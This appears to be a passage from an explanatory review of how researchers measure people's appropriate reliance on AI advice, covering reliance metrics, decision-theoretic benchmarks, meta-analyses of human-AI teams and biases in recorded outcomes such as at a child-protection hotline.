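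Some of the difference between experiments may come from how the measures are calculated. Schemmer and colleagues' formulas pool cases from all participants, so people who often start out wrong count for more in RAIR. Casolin and colleagues illustrate this with two participants, one who never takes correct advice and one who always does. If each starts out wrong once, the pooled RAIR is 0.50. If the second instead starts out wrong twice, it rises to 0.67, even though neither participant treats advice differently than before.

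Casolin and colleagues therefore calculate the rates for each person and average them. Some people have no relevant cases, so their rate is 0/0. The researchers record these rates as 50 per cent, which they consider neutral, but this pulls the group's average towards 50 per cent.

Researchers have also tried training people to be critical of the model. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) again used hotel reviews and analysed data from 234 people, 177 of whom received the training. The trained participants judged ten reviews with the model's advice. They then worked through eight practice reviews, correcting the model's highlighting and saying whether its advice was right, and received feedback before judging another ten reviews. The model was right on eight of every ten test reviews but only half of the practice reviews.

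| Average among people with the training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Switch fraction | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| RAIR | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| RSR | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Final accuracy | 0.67 | 0.63 |

People switched less after the training and became less accurate. He and colleagues suggest that seeing the model's mistakes early led people to underrate it. Across the whole study, participants guessed that the model was right on about six of every ten test reviews, but it was right on eight. The changes in switching and accuracy did not differ significantly from those in a control group that judged the eight practice reviews without training or feedback, so tiredness or harder reviews could also explain the decline.

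Raees and Papangelis's 2026 review lists two types of explanation, highlighting and examples, among the interventions with no effect on appropriate reliance. It lists as helpful both second opinions and designs that force people to think before accepting advice, although only one or two studies support each entry.

Campagner and colleagues applied their measures to four medical studies with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. Agreement with the AI reached 81 per cent, but that rate alone doesn't show how clinicians responded when they started out wrong and the AI was right. In the study of MRI scans, the odds of refusing the advice in those cases were almost seven times the odds of taking it (a self-anchoring bias of 6.94).

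### What 22 studies measured

Raees and Papangelis counted how many of the 22 studies in their review used each measure. The last two columns show what a researcher needs to calculate each one.

| Measure | Studies | First judgement needed | Correct answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 16 | No | Yes |
| Over-reliance | 13 | Depends on the definition | Yes |
| RAIR | 10 | Yes | Yes |
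| RSR | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| Under-reliance | 8 | Depends on the definition | Yes |
| Agreement with the model | 8 | No | No |
| Switch fraction | 8 | Yes | No |
| Accuracy after initial disagreement | 5 | Yes | Yes |

More studies measured over-reliance than under-reliance, which Raees and Papangelis consider an imbalance. A study that reports only over-reliance can make an intervention look successful when it only made people rely less on the model overall. If He and colleagues had judged the training in their experiment on RSR alone, they would have missed the larger drop in RAIR.

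Ten of the studies took the traditional view, ten took the appropriateness view and two took the dominance view. Twenty had participants make a first judgement in at least one experiment.

The studies often used substitutes for real users and systems too. Raees and Papangelis count 20 studies that recruited lay people and seven that simulated the AI instead of building one. Simulation lets researchers decide exactly which recommendations will be wrong. But a real model's mistakes tend to have causes, such as an unusual case or missing data, which an experienced worker might learn to recognize. Errors that researchers pick arbitrarily may have no such causes.

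### How much of the advice is wrong

Researchers also choose how much wrong advice participants receive. The model was right on 50 per cent of the test cases in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, 58 per cent in Casolin and colleagues' and 80 per cent in He and colleagues'. This choice can reverse a comparison between two people even if neither changes her behaviour. The selective person from the 100-case example has a RAIR and an RSR of 0.60, so her accuracy after disagreement is always 0.60. The accuracy of the other two depends on how often the model is right:

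| Share of disagreements where the model is right | Switches selectively | Always switches | Never switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 62.5% | 0.60 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

People who follow the model's advice selectively tend to score higher than people who always copy it when much of the advice in the task set is wrong, and lower when little of it is. If the model in real use is better than the one in the experiment, a researcher may warn people against copying it when copying would have served them well.

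Suppose the model in the hotel-review experiment had been right 86 per cent of the time, its usual accuracy, and participants had been right on 55 per cent of first answers and kept the switching rates that Schemmer and colleagues measured. If their errors were unrelated to the model's, about 64 per cent of final answers would have been right without explanations and 68 per cent with them. Copying the model would have given 86 per cent, so refusing good advice would have been a far bigger problem than accepting bad advice.

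This calculation assumes that people would switch equally often with a better model, but they may not. People who receive feedback can learn how reliable a model is and adjust. They have good reason to be warier of a model that is right half the time than of one that is right nine times in ten. A difference in RSR between two experiments may therefore reflect what participants knew about the model.

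Including more wrong advice than people would normally see gives researchers more cases for measuring RSR, which uses only cases where the advice is wrong and the person starts out right. A good model produces few of these. In a study by He and colleagues, participants saw two wrong recommendations in each set of ten, so one person's RSR for a set could only be 0, 0.5 or 1, or undefined if the person started out wrong on both. Campagner and colleagues criticise RAIR and RSR partly because rates based on a subset of cases have wider margins of error. In the 100-case example, an RSR of 9 in 15 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.36 to 0.80.

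### Reasonable choices that turn out badly

All these labels depend on how a choice turned out, which can be unfair to the person who made it. Suppose a model is right on 90 per cent of cases and a person on 60 per cent, their errors are unrelated, and she cannot tell which recommendations are wrong. In 100 cases, she can expect to disagree with the model 42 times, and the model will be right in 36 of those. Her best policy is to switch every time. But she will then give up a right answer six times, and a researcher will record six cases of over-reliance and an RSR of 0. Somebody who refuses the advice on a whim and happens to be right is credited with correct self-reliance.

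Schemmer and colleagues accept part of this. They distinguish random errors, which nobody can detect, from systematic errors, which follow a pattern that people may recognise. If all of a model's errors are random, they say, people should always follow it if on average it is more accurate than they are, and never follow it if it is less accurate. They intend their measures for tasks where a significant share of the errors is systematic, and they do not expect anyone to reach a RAIR and an RSR of 1. They add that people who make high-stakes decisions have a duty of oversight, so good average results may not excuse copying a model.

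Luck is also less of a problem when researchers compare groups. If they randomly assign people to see explanations or not, and give everyone the same cases, both groups face the same undetectable errors. A difference in RSR must then come from something else, such as the explanations or chance differences between the participants.

The reply is weaker when somebody uses the labels to assess an individual. A supervisor who reviews one wrong decision can't tell from the outcome whether the worker missed a warning sign or there was none to see. Even in an experiment, researchers seldom know how many errors people could have detected. Schemmer and colleagues concede that people judge these hotel reviews only slightly better than chance, so their participants may have had little to go on when the model was wrong. An RSR of 0.70 could be close to the best possible in one task and poor in another.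 To find out which, a researcher has to estimate how well a person could have done with the information available. Decision-theoretic measures of reliance are meant to provide that benchmark.

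## How much accuracy is possible at a given level of agreement, and where is it lost?

A person's agreement with a model and the model's own accuracy together limit how accurate the person can be. In a yes-or-no task, there are two ways to reach a right answer: follow right advice or reject wrong advice. Let a be the share of cases in which the person agrees with the model, m the share in which the model is right, and x the share in which both are true. The other shares follow from these:

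| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person agrees | x | a − x | a |
| Person disagrees | m − x | 1 − a − m + x | 1 − a |
| Total | m | 1 − m | 1 |

The person is right in the top-left and bottom-right cells, so:

Accuracy = x + (1 − a − m + x) = 1 − a − m + 2x

None of the four shares can be negative. That means x can't be larger than a or m, and can't be smaller than 0 or a + m − 1. Putting the largest and smallest possible x into the formula gives the limits:

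|a + m − 1| ≤ accuracy ≤ 1 − |a − m|

Suppose a person agrees with the model on 80 of 100 cases and the model is right on 70. At best, she follows all 70 right recommendations and 10 wrong ones, rejects the other 20 wrong ones, and gets 90 cases right. At worst, she follows all 30 wrong recommendations, rejects 20 right ones, and gets 50 cases right. Her accuracy can therefore be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9 at an agreement rate of 0.8.

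In the earlier example of ten referrals, workers Q and R each agreed with the model on seven, and the model matched the later record on seven. Each worker could therefore have got anywhere from 4 to 10 correct. R got 10 and Q got 6.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) derive the same limits in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*. A person can be right every time only if a equals m, so they call agreement above the model's accuracy over-reliance and agreement below it under-reliance. But a person whose agreement rate equals the model's accuracy can still follow wrong recommendations and reject correct ones. If a and m are both 0.7, her accuracy can be as low as 0.4.

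The limits also imply that a person can beat a model only if she agrees with it in more than 2m − 1 of cases. That is 40 per cent if the model is right 70 per cent of the time, and 80 per cent if it is right 90 per cent of the time.

### Following more advice and following better advice

If a person can't tell right advice from wrong, she follows both equally often. Her expected accuracy is then:

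Accuracy without discernment = am + (1 − a)(1 − m)

With a at 0.8 and m at 0.7, this is 0.62. When the model is right more than half the time, this value rises with agreement but never exceeds the model's accuracy. An explanation that only makes people follow the model more often can therefore raise their accuracy.

Schoeffer and colleagues compare two invented explanations for a model that is right 70 per cent of the time. Without an explanation, people follow half the recommendations at random and are right on 50 per cent of cases. The first explanation lowers agreement to 30 per cent, but all the recommendations people follow are correct. The second raises agreement to 90 per cent, but all the recommendations people reject are correct. Accuracy rises to 60 per cent with either explanation, so a researcher who measured only accuracy would consider them equally good.

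They also reanalyse published experiments. One compared static with interactive explanations. Another compared explanations that highlighted features relevant to the task with explanations that highlighted gendered features. Their figures imply the following rates:

| Group | Agreement | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: static explanations | 85.9% | 85% | 87% | 61.5% |
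| Experiment 1: interactive explanations | 87.9% | 86% | 92% | 60.7% |
| Experiment 2: no explanation | 59.6% | 67% | 50% | 59.5% |
| Experiment 2: task-relevant features | 61.0% | 66% | 55% | 56.9% |
| Experiment 2: gendered features | 56.5% | 63% | 48% | 58.0% |

In the first experiment, people followed wrong advice slightly more often than right advice. The model alone was right on about 67 per cent of cases, so people would have been more accurate if they had always followed it. In the second experiment, people could tell right advice from wrong to some extent, but neither type of explanation improved their ability to do this. The task-relevant explanations mostly made people accept more wrong advice, and the gendered ones made them accept less advice, whether right or wrong.

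Schoeffer and colleagues summarise such results in a score for the quality of reliance, which is 0 at the lower accuracy limit and 1 at the upper. The two groups in the first experiment score 0.29 and 0.22, and the three in the second score between 0.50 and 0.53. Both limits depend on the model's accuracy, so it is doubtful that the score is independent of that accuracy and comparable across experiments, as Schoeffer and colleagues hold. A person who followed advice at random, at the agreement rates in these experiments, would score about 0.33 in the first and 0.43 in the second, so some of the gap between the experiments comes from the models.

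People can also beat a model by luck. If a model is right on seven of ten cases, a person who follows seven of its recommendations, chosen at random, has an 18 per cent chance of being more accurate than the model. If the model is right on 60 of 100 cases and the person follows 95 randomly chosen recommendations, the chance is about 31 per cent.

### What the person could have known

A person can reliably reach the upper limit on accuracy only if she can tell which recommendations are wrong. In the earlier example of 100 cases, the person agreed with the model on 81 and the model was right on 75, so she could have got at least 56 and at most 94 right. She got 74. If nothing in the cases distinguished good advice from bad, nobody could have reached 94 except by luck.

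Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman, in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, replace the upper limit with the best result a person could expect from the information she had. They argue that the usual definitions can lead to opposite conclusions. The person in the example did slightly worse than the model, which suggests she should have followed it more, but 16 of her 26 errors came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests she should have followed it less.

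Their framework treats the final decision as a choice between the person's own first judgement and the model's recommendation. The reliance level is the share of disagreements in which the person chooses the model's recommendation, which is the same as the switch fraction. She switched in 21 of her 40 disagreements, so her reliance level was 0.525.

Suppose the 40 disagreements are of two kinds, and she has the information to tell them apart. Twenty are routine cases, where the model is right with probability 0.9. In the other 20, the file contains a detail that the model does not use, and the model is right with probability 0.35. On average, the model is then right in 18 + 7 = 25 of the 40, as before.

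| Quantity | Meaning | Correct decisions in 40 disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Rational baseline | The better of always keeping one's own answer and always taking the model's | 25 |
| Rational benchmark | The best expected result from using the information in each case | 31 |
| Benchmark at the person's reliance level | The best expected result with the same number of switches as the person made | 30.7 |
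| Behavioural performance | The person's own result | 24 |

The baseline is 25 correct decisions, because always taking the model's answer gives 25 and never taking it gives 15. To reach the benchmark, she would switch in all 20 routine cases and keep her own answer in the other 20, for an expected 18 + 13 = 31. The appropriate reliance level is therefore 20 in 40, or 0.5. Even with this ideal use of the information, she would take wrong advice in two routine cases and reject right advice in seven of the others, so her RAIR would be only 0.72 and her RSR only 0.87.

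She actually switched 21 times. The best way to do that is to switch in all the routine cases and one of the others, which gives 18 + 0.35 + (19 × 0.65) = 30.7. The framework then splits her shortfall in two, using the gap between baseline and benchmark (31 − 25 = 6 cases) as the unit:

Reliance loss = (31 − 30.7) / 6 = 0.05

Discrimination loss = (30.7 − 24) / 6 ≈ 1.12

Reliance loss is the accuracy lost by switching too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss is the accuracy lost by switching in the wrong cases. By this definition she over-relies, since her reliance level is above 0.5, but the extra switch loses her only 0.3 of a correct decision. Telling her to follow the model a bit less would hardly help, because she needs to learn which disagreements are routine.

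The people who always or never switch have a very different pattern:

| | Switches selectively | Always switches | Never switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 24 | 25 | 15 |
| Benchmark at the same reliance level | 30.7 | 25 | 15 |
| Reliance loss | 0.05 | 1 | 2.67 |
| Discrimination loss | 1.12 | 0 | 0 |

The first two people have almost the same number of correct decisions but opposite kinds of loss. The people who always or never switch have no discrimination loss because they never choose between cases, so a discrimination loss of zero does not mean that someone can recognise good advice. The selective person has the largest discrimination loss, although she made 24 correct decisions and could expect only about 20 if she switched at random 21 times.

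Losses are measured in units of the gap between baseline and benchmark, so a small gap can also make them look large. She made seven fewer correct decisions than the benchmark, and the gap was six cases, so her total loss was 1.17. If her own judgement had added less to the model's and the gap had been one case, the same shortfall would have been a total loss of 7. To compare two experiments, a reader needs the size of the gap as well as the losses.

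An advantage of the framework is that it measures how much a mistake in reliance lowers the expected result. If the person and the model are equally likely to be right, every level of reliance gives the same expected result, so she loses nothing by relying too much or too little. A method that only compares her switch rate with an ideal rate could still record an error.

### Three experiments reanalysed

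Guo and colleagues apply the framework to three published experiments. In one of them, published by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan in 2019, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The reanalysis covers five groups who saw the model's prediction, either alone or with randomly highlighted words, similar reviews, highlights on the words that influenced the model's prediction, or a statement of the model's accuracy. Lai and Tan found that people were most accurate, and followed the model most, when they saw its accuracy.

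In the reanalysis, the baseline (here, always following the model) was above the participants' results in almost every group, and the benchmark was only slightly above the baseline. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was a poor test of whether people and a model can do better together, because even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from the participants' first judgements.

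They also find that the group shown meaningful highlighting and the group shown the model's accuracy had similar reliance losses, but the accuracy group had a smaller discrimination loss. They suggest that the accuracy figure helped people recognise when the model was more likely to be right than they were. The figure was the same for every review, so it is hard to see how it could have done this. Discrimination loss also must approach zero as people come close to always following the model, so some of the difference may come from how often the accuracy group followed it.

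In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues avoided the problem of a much stronger model by choosing one about as accurate as their participants. Guo and colleagues reanalyse the part of the experiment that used multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. People saw the model's recommendation without an explanation, with an explanation for its top answer, with explanations for its top two answers, or with a mixture of the last two. With the model's help, people did better than either they or the model did alone, but explanations did not improve the result. Bansal and colleagues suspected that people relied too much on the model, because explanations helped them when it was right and hurt them when it was wrong.

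The reanalysis also found that people relied on the model more than was ideal, but this caused very little loss. Nearly all the loss was discrimination loss. People also achieved only a small part of the possible improvement over the baseline. Guo and colleagues recommend explanations that help people recognise where the model is likely to fail, instead of ones that raise or lower their trust in it generally. This differs from the remedy that the original diagnosis suggests.

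In the third experiment, by Riccardo Fogliato, Alexandra Chouldechova and Zachary Lipton (2021), people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. One group saw the model's prediction from the start, and another made a prediction before seeing it. Everyone gave a probability and a yes-or-no answer. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups.

In the main reanalysis, people who predicted first had lower reliance loss but slightly higher discrimination loss. Predicting first seems to have brought their rate of switching closer to the ideal without helping them choose when to switch. However, the appendix describes the opposite result for reliance loss when the benchmark is estimated in another way, even though it states that all the conclusions held. This makes the finding on predicting first less secure than those of the other two reanalyses.

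Guo and colleagues also conclude that people did better when they gave probabilities than when they answered yes or no. At least part of that difference comes from the scoring rule, which is 1 − (answer − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a re-arrest and 0 otherwise. A participant who knows that a defendant has a 65 per cent chance of re-arrest can expect a score of 0.65 for answering "yes" and 0.77 for answering "65 per cent". Their other comparison is more convincing. With the model's help, people improved on unaided human predictions when they gave probabilities, but not when they answered yes or no.

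### Do people and models do better together?

Complementary performance means a person with a model's advice does better than both the person alone and the model alone. Schemmer and colleagues use the same test for appropriate reliance, and in Guo and colleagues' framework, passing it means scoring above the rational baseline.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07).

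| Comparison with the better of human and AI alone | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating open-ended content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Human better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Whether people or the AI were more accurate alone made the biggest difference to how well they did together. In one set of tasks with the same design, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time in each task. With hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. With pictures of birds, they were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI, which was better than either alone.

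Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI, which in Guo and colleagues' terms would mean a smaller discrimination loss. Alternatively, they may have more correct answers to contribute when the AI is wrong, which raises the benchmark. The averages can't separate these explanations. The experiments varied greatly, so an average of −0.23 is a poor prediction for any particular workplace.

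These results mostly concern older AI systems, but later evidence on generative AI is similar. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 of the results, fewer than one in ten, included a measurement of the AI alone, which is needed to tell whether people and AI complemented each other. In those, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The estimate was −0.20 without the outlying experiments.

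In the newer analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. In most of the older experiments, both made the whole decision and the person chose between the two decisions. The finding about dividing the work is exploratory because the researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of tests. Experiments that divide the work may also differ in other ways.

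AI agents searched for and selected the studies for the 2026 analysis and extracted the data. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves and used an AI model from a different company for further checks. That model agreed with 90 per cent of the decisions on titles and abstracts and 83 per cent of those on full papers. The researchers consider their own checks too small to establish reliability. However, the main result agrees with that of the 2024 analysis, which used almost entirely different studies, so it is less likely to be due to errors by the agents.

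People can lose a lot by not using a model's answers. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for physicians without it and 92 per cent for the model alone. Dividing the 16-point shortfall into reliance loss and discrimination loss would also require the physicians' first judgements and the model's advice on each case.

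Better information about individual recommendations may make people's decisions more accurate. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes AI advisers that were each right 66 per cent of the time but differed in how well their stated confidence separated right advice from wrong. This was measured by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right recommendation has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. When the AUC was higher, people more often achieved complementary performance, meaning they were more accurate with the AI than either was alone. When the AUC was 0.1 higher, their accuracy relative to the better of the two was about two percentage points higher.

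The 2024 meta-analysis found no average effect from showing people the AI's confidence. The two findings are compatible, because a confidence figure can reduce discrimination loss only if it is higher for right advice than for wrong advice. Experiments that record only whether participants saw a figure will mix informative figures with useless ones.

Complementary performance is not always the right goal. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that the law, safety or ethics may rule out full automation. A county that has decided not to let a model screen child protection referrals on its own may care most about whether its workers do better with the model's score than without it.

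### What a researcher has to know to calculate the losses

Guo and colleagues' calculation requires the person's first judgement, and asking for one can change the result. In an image-labelling experiment that Schoeffer and colleagues reanalyse, people who answered before seeing the advice followed it less and were less accurate than people who saw it immediately. The framework also assumes that the final answer is either the person's first judgement or the model's prediction, so it doesn't cover someone who first estimates a risk of 20 per cent, sees a prediction of 60 per cent and settles on 40.

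The researcher also has to know how bad each kind of error is. Suppose that in all 40 disagreements the worker wants to investigate and the model recommends dismissal. If both kinds of error are equally bad, she should follow the model only in the 20 routine cases, where it is right nine times in ten. But if a wrong dismissal is more than nine times as bad as a needless investigation, she should investigate in all 40. The appropriate reliance level then falls from 0.5 to 0, even though the model and the worker are as accurate as before.

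People in an experiment may also care about consequences other than accuracy, such as the penalty that workers in Almog's study expected for switching. Researchers who use a payoff that counts only correct answers would treat this caution as a mistake.

Estimating the benchmark is harder still. It was easy in the example because there were only two kinds of disagreement, with known probabilities. Real cases, such as hotel reviews, are nearly all different, so a researcher can't count how often the model is right on identical cases. Guo and colleagues therefore estimate an upper bound by treating the experiment's data as the full truth, and a lower bound by grouping similar cases and checking on held-out data that the groups are not too fine.

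Their main results use the upper bound, which can be far too generous. If every case is unique, the imagined decision-maker effectively knows all the answers. In the 100-case example, she would get all 40 disagreements right instead of 31, by switching in the 25 where the model is right. The results for the real person change as follows:

| | True probabilities known | Every case treated as unique |
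|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 31 | 40 |
| Appropriate reliance level | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| Benchmark at 21 switches | 30.7 | 36 |
| Reliance loss | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Discrimination loss | 1.12 | 0.80 |
| Verdict on a reliance level of 0.525 | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |

The person behaves the same way in both columns, but she is classed as over-reliant in the first and under-reliant in the second. Discrimination loss is the larger loss in both, so that finding is safer here than any conclusion about whether she switched too often. Guo and colleagues report that their conclusions held when they grouped similar cases, apart from the conflicting description of the re-arrest experiment.

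The benchmark can also be too low, because it uses only the information the researcher has recorded. A call screener may also hear hesitation in a caller's voice or remember the family from a previous report. If she uses this information well, she could be more accurate than the supposed best possible result.

Finally, every quantity in the framework requires a correct answer for each case, but a county's record of which children entered care may not provide that answer.

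## What if the model's target is not what the decision is for?

Allegheny County's records show whether a child entered court-ordered care within two years of a referral. The call screener must decide whether the county should investigate the family now. If the county investigates, gets the parents help and the child stays safely at home, the investigation may have been the right decision, but it counts as a mistake when accuracy is measured against the model's target, entry into court-ordered care.

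Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, describe how a recorded outcome can come apart from what people want a decision to achieve.

### Information, decisions and outcomes

Their framework is a causal diagram, in which an arrow from one thing to another means that the first can affect the second. It has five parts:

| Part | Symbol | At the Allegheny hotline |
|---|---|---|
| Data the model uses | X | Administrative records and the type of allegation |
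| Information only the person has | Z | What the caller says, and why the caller may be saying it |
| Decision | D | Investigate or dismiss |
| Predictive target | Y | Court-ordered care within two years |
| Decision goal | Y* | Keeping the child safe, which no database records directly |

The model's prediction depends only on X, while the person's decision can depend on both X and Z. The decision can then affect both the goal and the target. For example, an investigation may make a child safer and may also lead to her removal.

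In many experiments, the participant's decision does not affect what is being predicted, such as the number of jellybeans in a jar or whether a hotel review is genuine.

Guerdan and colleagues name five sources of bias, meaning systematic differences between the goal and the target. Measurement error can occur in any task. Intervention effects, selective labels, selection bias and confounding occur only when decisions can affect outcomes.

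### A record that measures something else

Measurement error is a systematic gap between the goal and what was recorded. Guerdan and colleagues cite a health model, described by Ziad Obermeyer and others in 2019, that predicted the cost of patients' care as a stand-in for their need for care. Costs are easy to find in a database, but two equally ill patients can have different costs if one has trouble seeing a doctor. Predicting cost instead of need led to racial disparities in access to health resources.

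Random errors in the record do limited damage. If a share e of the records is wrong about the goal, and the errors have nothing to do with the person's decisions, then in a yes-or-no task:

Accuracy on the target = e + (1 − 2e) × accuracy on the goal

With e at 0.1, a person who is right about the goal in 80 per cent of cases scores 74 per cent, and a person who is right in 60 per cent scores 58 per cent. The gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 16, but the better decision-maker still scores higher.

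Systematic errors in the target can make the better decision-maker score worse, because a model fitted to the records reproduces those errors. Suppose a model predicts the cost of 100 patients perfectly. Cost reflects need for 80 of them, but the other 20 are seriously ill and have cost little. A nurse who copies the model scores 100 per cent against the target and leaves those 20 without extra care. Another nurse recognises all 20 and follows the model for everyone else. All her decisions are right, but she scores only 80 per cent against the target, and a researcher who treats cost as the correct answer will record 20 cases of under-reliance.

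### Decisions that change the outcome

An intervention effect is a change that the decision itself causes in the outcome. Suppose a county receives 100 referrals with high scores, and 60 of them would end in a child's removal if the county did nothing. The county investigates all 100, and the help that follows prevents 20 removals. The county then records 40 removals, so accuracy on the target is 40 per cent. The 20 investigations that kept a family together count as false alarms.

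A worker who dismissed all 100 referrals would also be right on 40 per cent, because 60 removals would follow and 40 would not. The comparison gets stranger as the help gets better:

| Removals that investigation and help prevent | Accuracy of investigating all 100 | Accuracy of dismissing all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% |
| 20 | 40% | 40% |
| 30 | 30% | 40% |

The county's involvement can also increase the number of recorded removals. One Allegheny screener told Kawakami and colleagues that involvement was bound to raise the risk of removal, "because we're the only ones that can remove the children". If investigating the 100 families prevented 20 of 60 removals but caused 10 others, the records would show 50. In those 10 cases, the decision to investigate would count as correct whether or not the children needed to leave home.

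This problem also affects models. A model fitted to the records in the first version of this example would put the risk for such referrals at 40 per cent, although the risk without help is 60 per cent. Guerdan and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Amanda Coston and others, which showed that such models underestimate the risk for high-risk people who would respond best to help. The Allegheny developers wanted to assess "latent risk" before the county steps in, but they fitted the model to children whose referrals the county had investigated. The outcomes therefore already include any effect of the investigation or of the help that followed.

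To avoid this, a developer has to estimate what would have happened under a decision that nobody made. A school that rations tutoring needs to know which students would fail without a tutor, and a bank that rations loans needs to know which applicants would repay one.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

If a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have been re-arrested if released. This is the selective labels problem: outcomes are recorded only for cases in which somebody made a particular decision. It also arises in child protection, where a case has an investigation result only if somebody chose to investigate it (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2023, *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*).

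Even completely accurate records of the investigated cases can mislead. In another invented example, workers S and T each screen 100 referrals, and in each set 40 children are in danger. Investigators always find out whether a child is in danger, but they visit only the families that the worker sends to them.

| | Worker S | Worker T |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals investigated | 50 | 10 |
| Children in danger among those investigated | 35 | 10 |
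| Children in danger among those dismissed | 5 | 30 |
| Accuracy on investigated referrals | 70% | 100% |
| Accuracy on all referrals | 80% | 70% |

T looks perfect because T investigates only the most obvious cases. The 30 children whom T missed do not appear in the data, and better records of what investigators find would not reveal them.

Researchers who study reliance can score a worker's override of the model only when she investigates a referral that the model recommended dismissing, because the investigation shows whether she was right. If she dismisses a referral that the model recommended investigating, there is no investigation to check her decision against.

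Removal from the home is slightly different, since a child whose referral the county dismissed can still enter care after a later report. But if nobody reports the family again, the record shows no removal whether the child is safe or not. Suppose nobody reports any of the dismissed families again, and the county removes every child whom investigators find in danger. A researcher who counted a dismissal as correct whenever the record showed no removal would score S at 85 per cent and T at 100.

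Some cases are also more likely than others to be recorded. Guerdan and colleagues call this selection bias, and cite evidence that models predicting re-arrest perform worse for groups to whom judges have historically denied bail. Suppose judges release 900 of 1,000 defendants from one group and 300 of 1,000 from another, and a model would be right about 80 per cent of the first group and 60 per cent of the second. Its accuracy would be 70 per cent among all 2,000 defendants but 75 per cent among those released, because three-quarters of them come from the first group. A person who copied the model would have the same inflated score.

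Researchers can sometimes estimate some of the missing outcomes. If some judges release more people than others, the outcomes of defendants whom only the lenient judges release give some idea of what would have happened if stricter judges had released similar defendants. But Holstein and colleagues warn that corrections for selective labels assume that people had no relevant information beyond the model's data. That assumption is hard to believe at a hotline, where the screener has spoken to the caller and the model has no access to the conversation.

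The assumption fails when information outside the data has influenced both the past decision and the outcome, which is called confounding. For example, 200 patients have medical records that look the same, but their physician also sees each patient's electrocardiogram, which the database lacks. She treats the 100 patients whose electrocardiograms look bad, which lowers their risk of a heart attack from 50 per cent to 30 per cent. The other 100 have a risk of 10 per cent, and she leaves them untreated because their electrocardiograms look fine. A researcher who has only the medical records will find 30 heart attacks among the treated patients and 10 among the untreated, so treatment will appear to have tripled the risk.

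The error also affects the physician's score. To judge her decisions, the researcher needs to know how many treated patients would have had a heart attack without treatment. An estimate based on the untreated patients would be 10, so 90 treatments would look needless. In fact, 50 of the treated patients would have had a heart attack, and 50 treatments were needless.

### Immediate safety and removal within two years

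Another problem at Allegheny's hotline is that the model's target differs from the workers' aims. Kawakami and colleagues learned this by sitting beside workers on the job. On two visits within two weeks, they watched screeners take 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation with the tool's help. They also watched two supervisors make 14 decisions in an hour and a half. They asked the workers to think aloud as they decided, and later interviewed them for about 47 minutes on average. The researchers then sorted 1,529 codes from their notes and transcripts into four themes: what workers know about a case beyond the model's data, what they believe about the tool, pressure from the organisation, and differences between the model's target and the workers' aims.

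Screeners and supervisors said they base their decisions on evidence of immediate danger to the child. One screener said the risk of removal within two years sometimes did not feel very relevant to the decision. Some workers rejected screening on long-term risk altogether. Others thought it could complement their focus on immediate danger, but did not know how they were supposed to combine the two.

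The county chose the long horizon because the tool's designers wanted workers to consider what might happen later as well as what the caller was reporting. In 2018, a deputy director of the county's human services department said workers had to get past their focus on the current allegation by learning to trust the score. That may be true of some workers, but a person can believe that a score predicts removal accurately and still think that removal in two years' time is the wrong basis for deciding whether to send an investigator today.

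Two examples from the interviews show why this matters for measurement. In one, a child's score seemed high mainly because the data included a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. The workers saw no other sign of immediate danger and overrode the score. In the other, a supervisor described high scores for teenagers reported only for missing school. She might accept that such a teenager has a high chance of entering care and still see no reason to investigate the report.

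The workers in the father's case had information relevant to the target, so their override could well improve accuracy on it. The supervisor's objection to the truancy scores is about the goal, so better predictions would not answer it. Guerdan and colleagues describe a thought experiment by Alexandra Chouldechova and others, the "Oracle Test", that distinguishes these two kinds of concern by considering which would remain if a model predicted its target perfectly. The concern about the father would disappear, because a perfect model would already have allowed for his absence, but the concern about truancy would remain.

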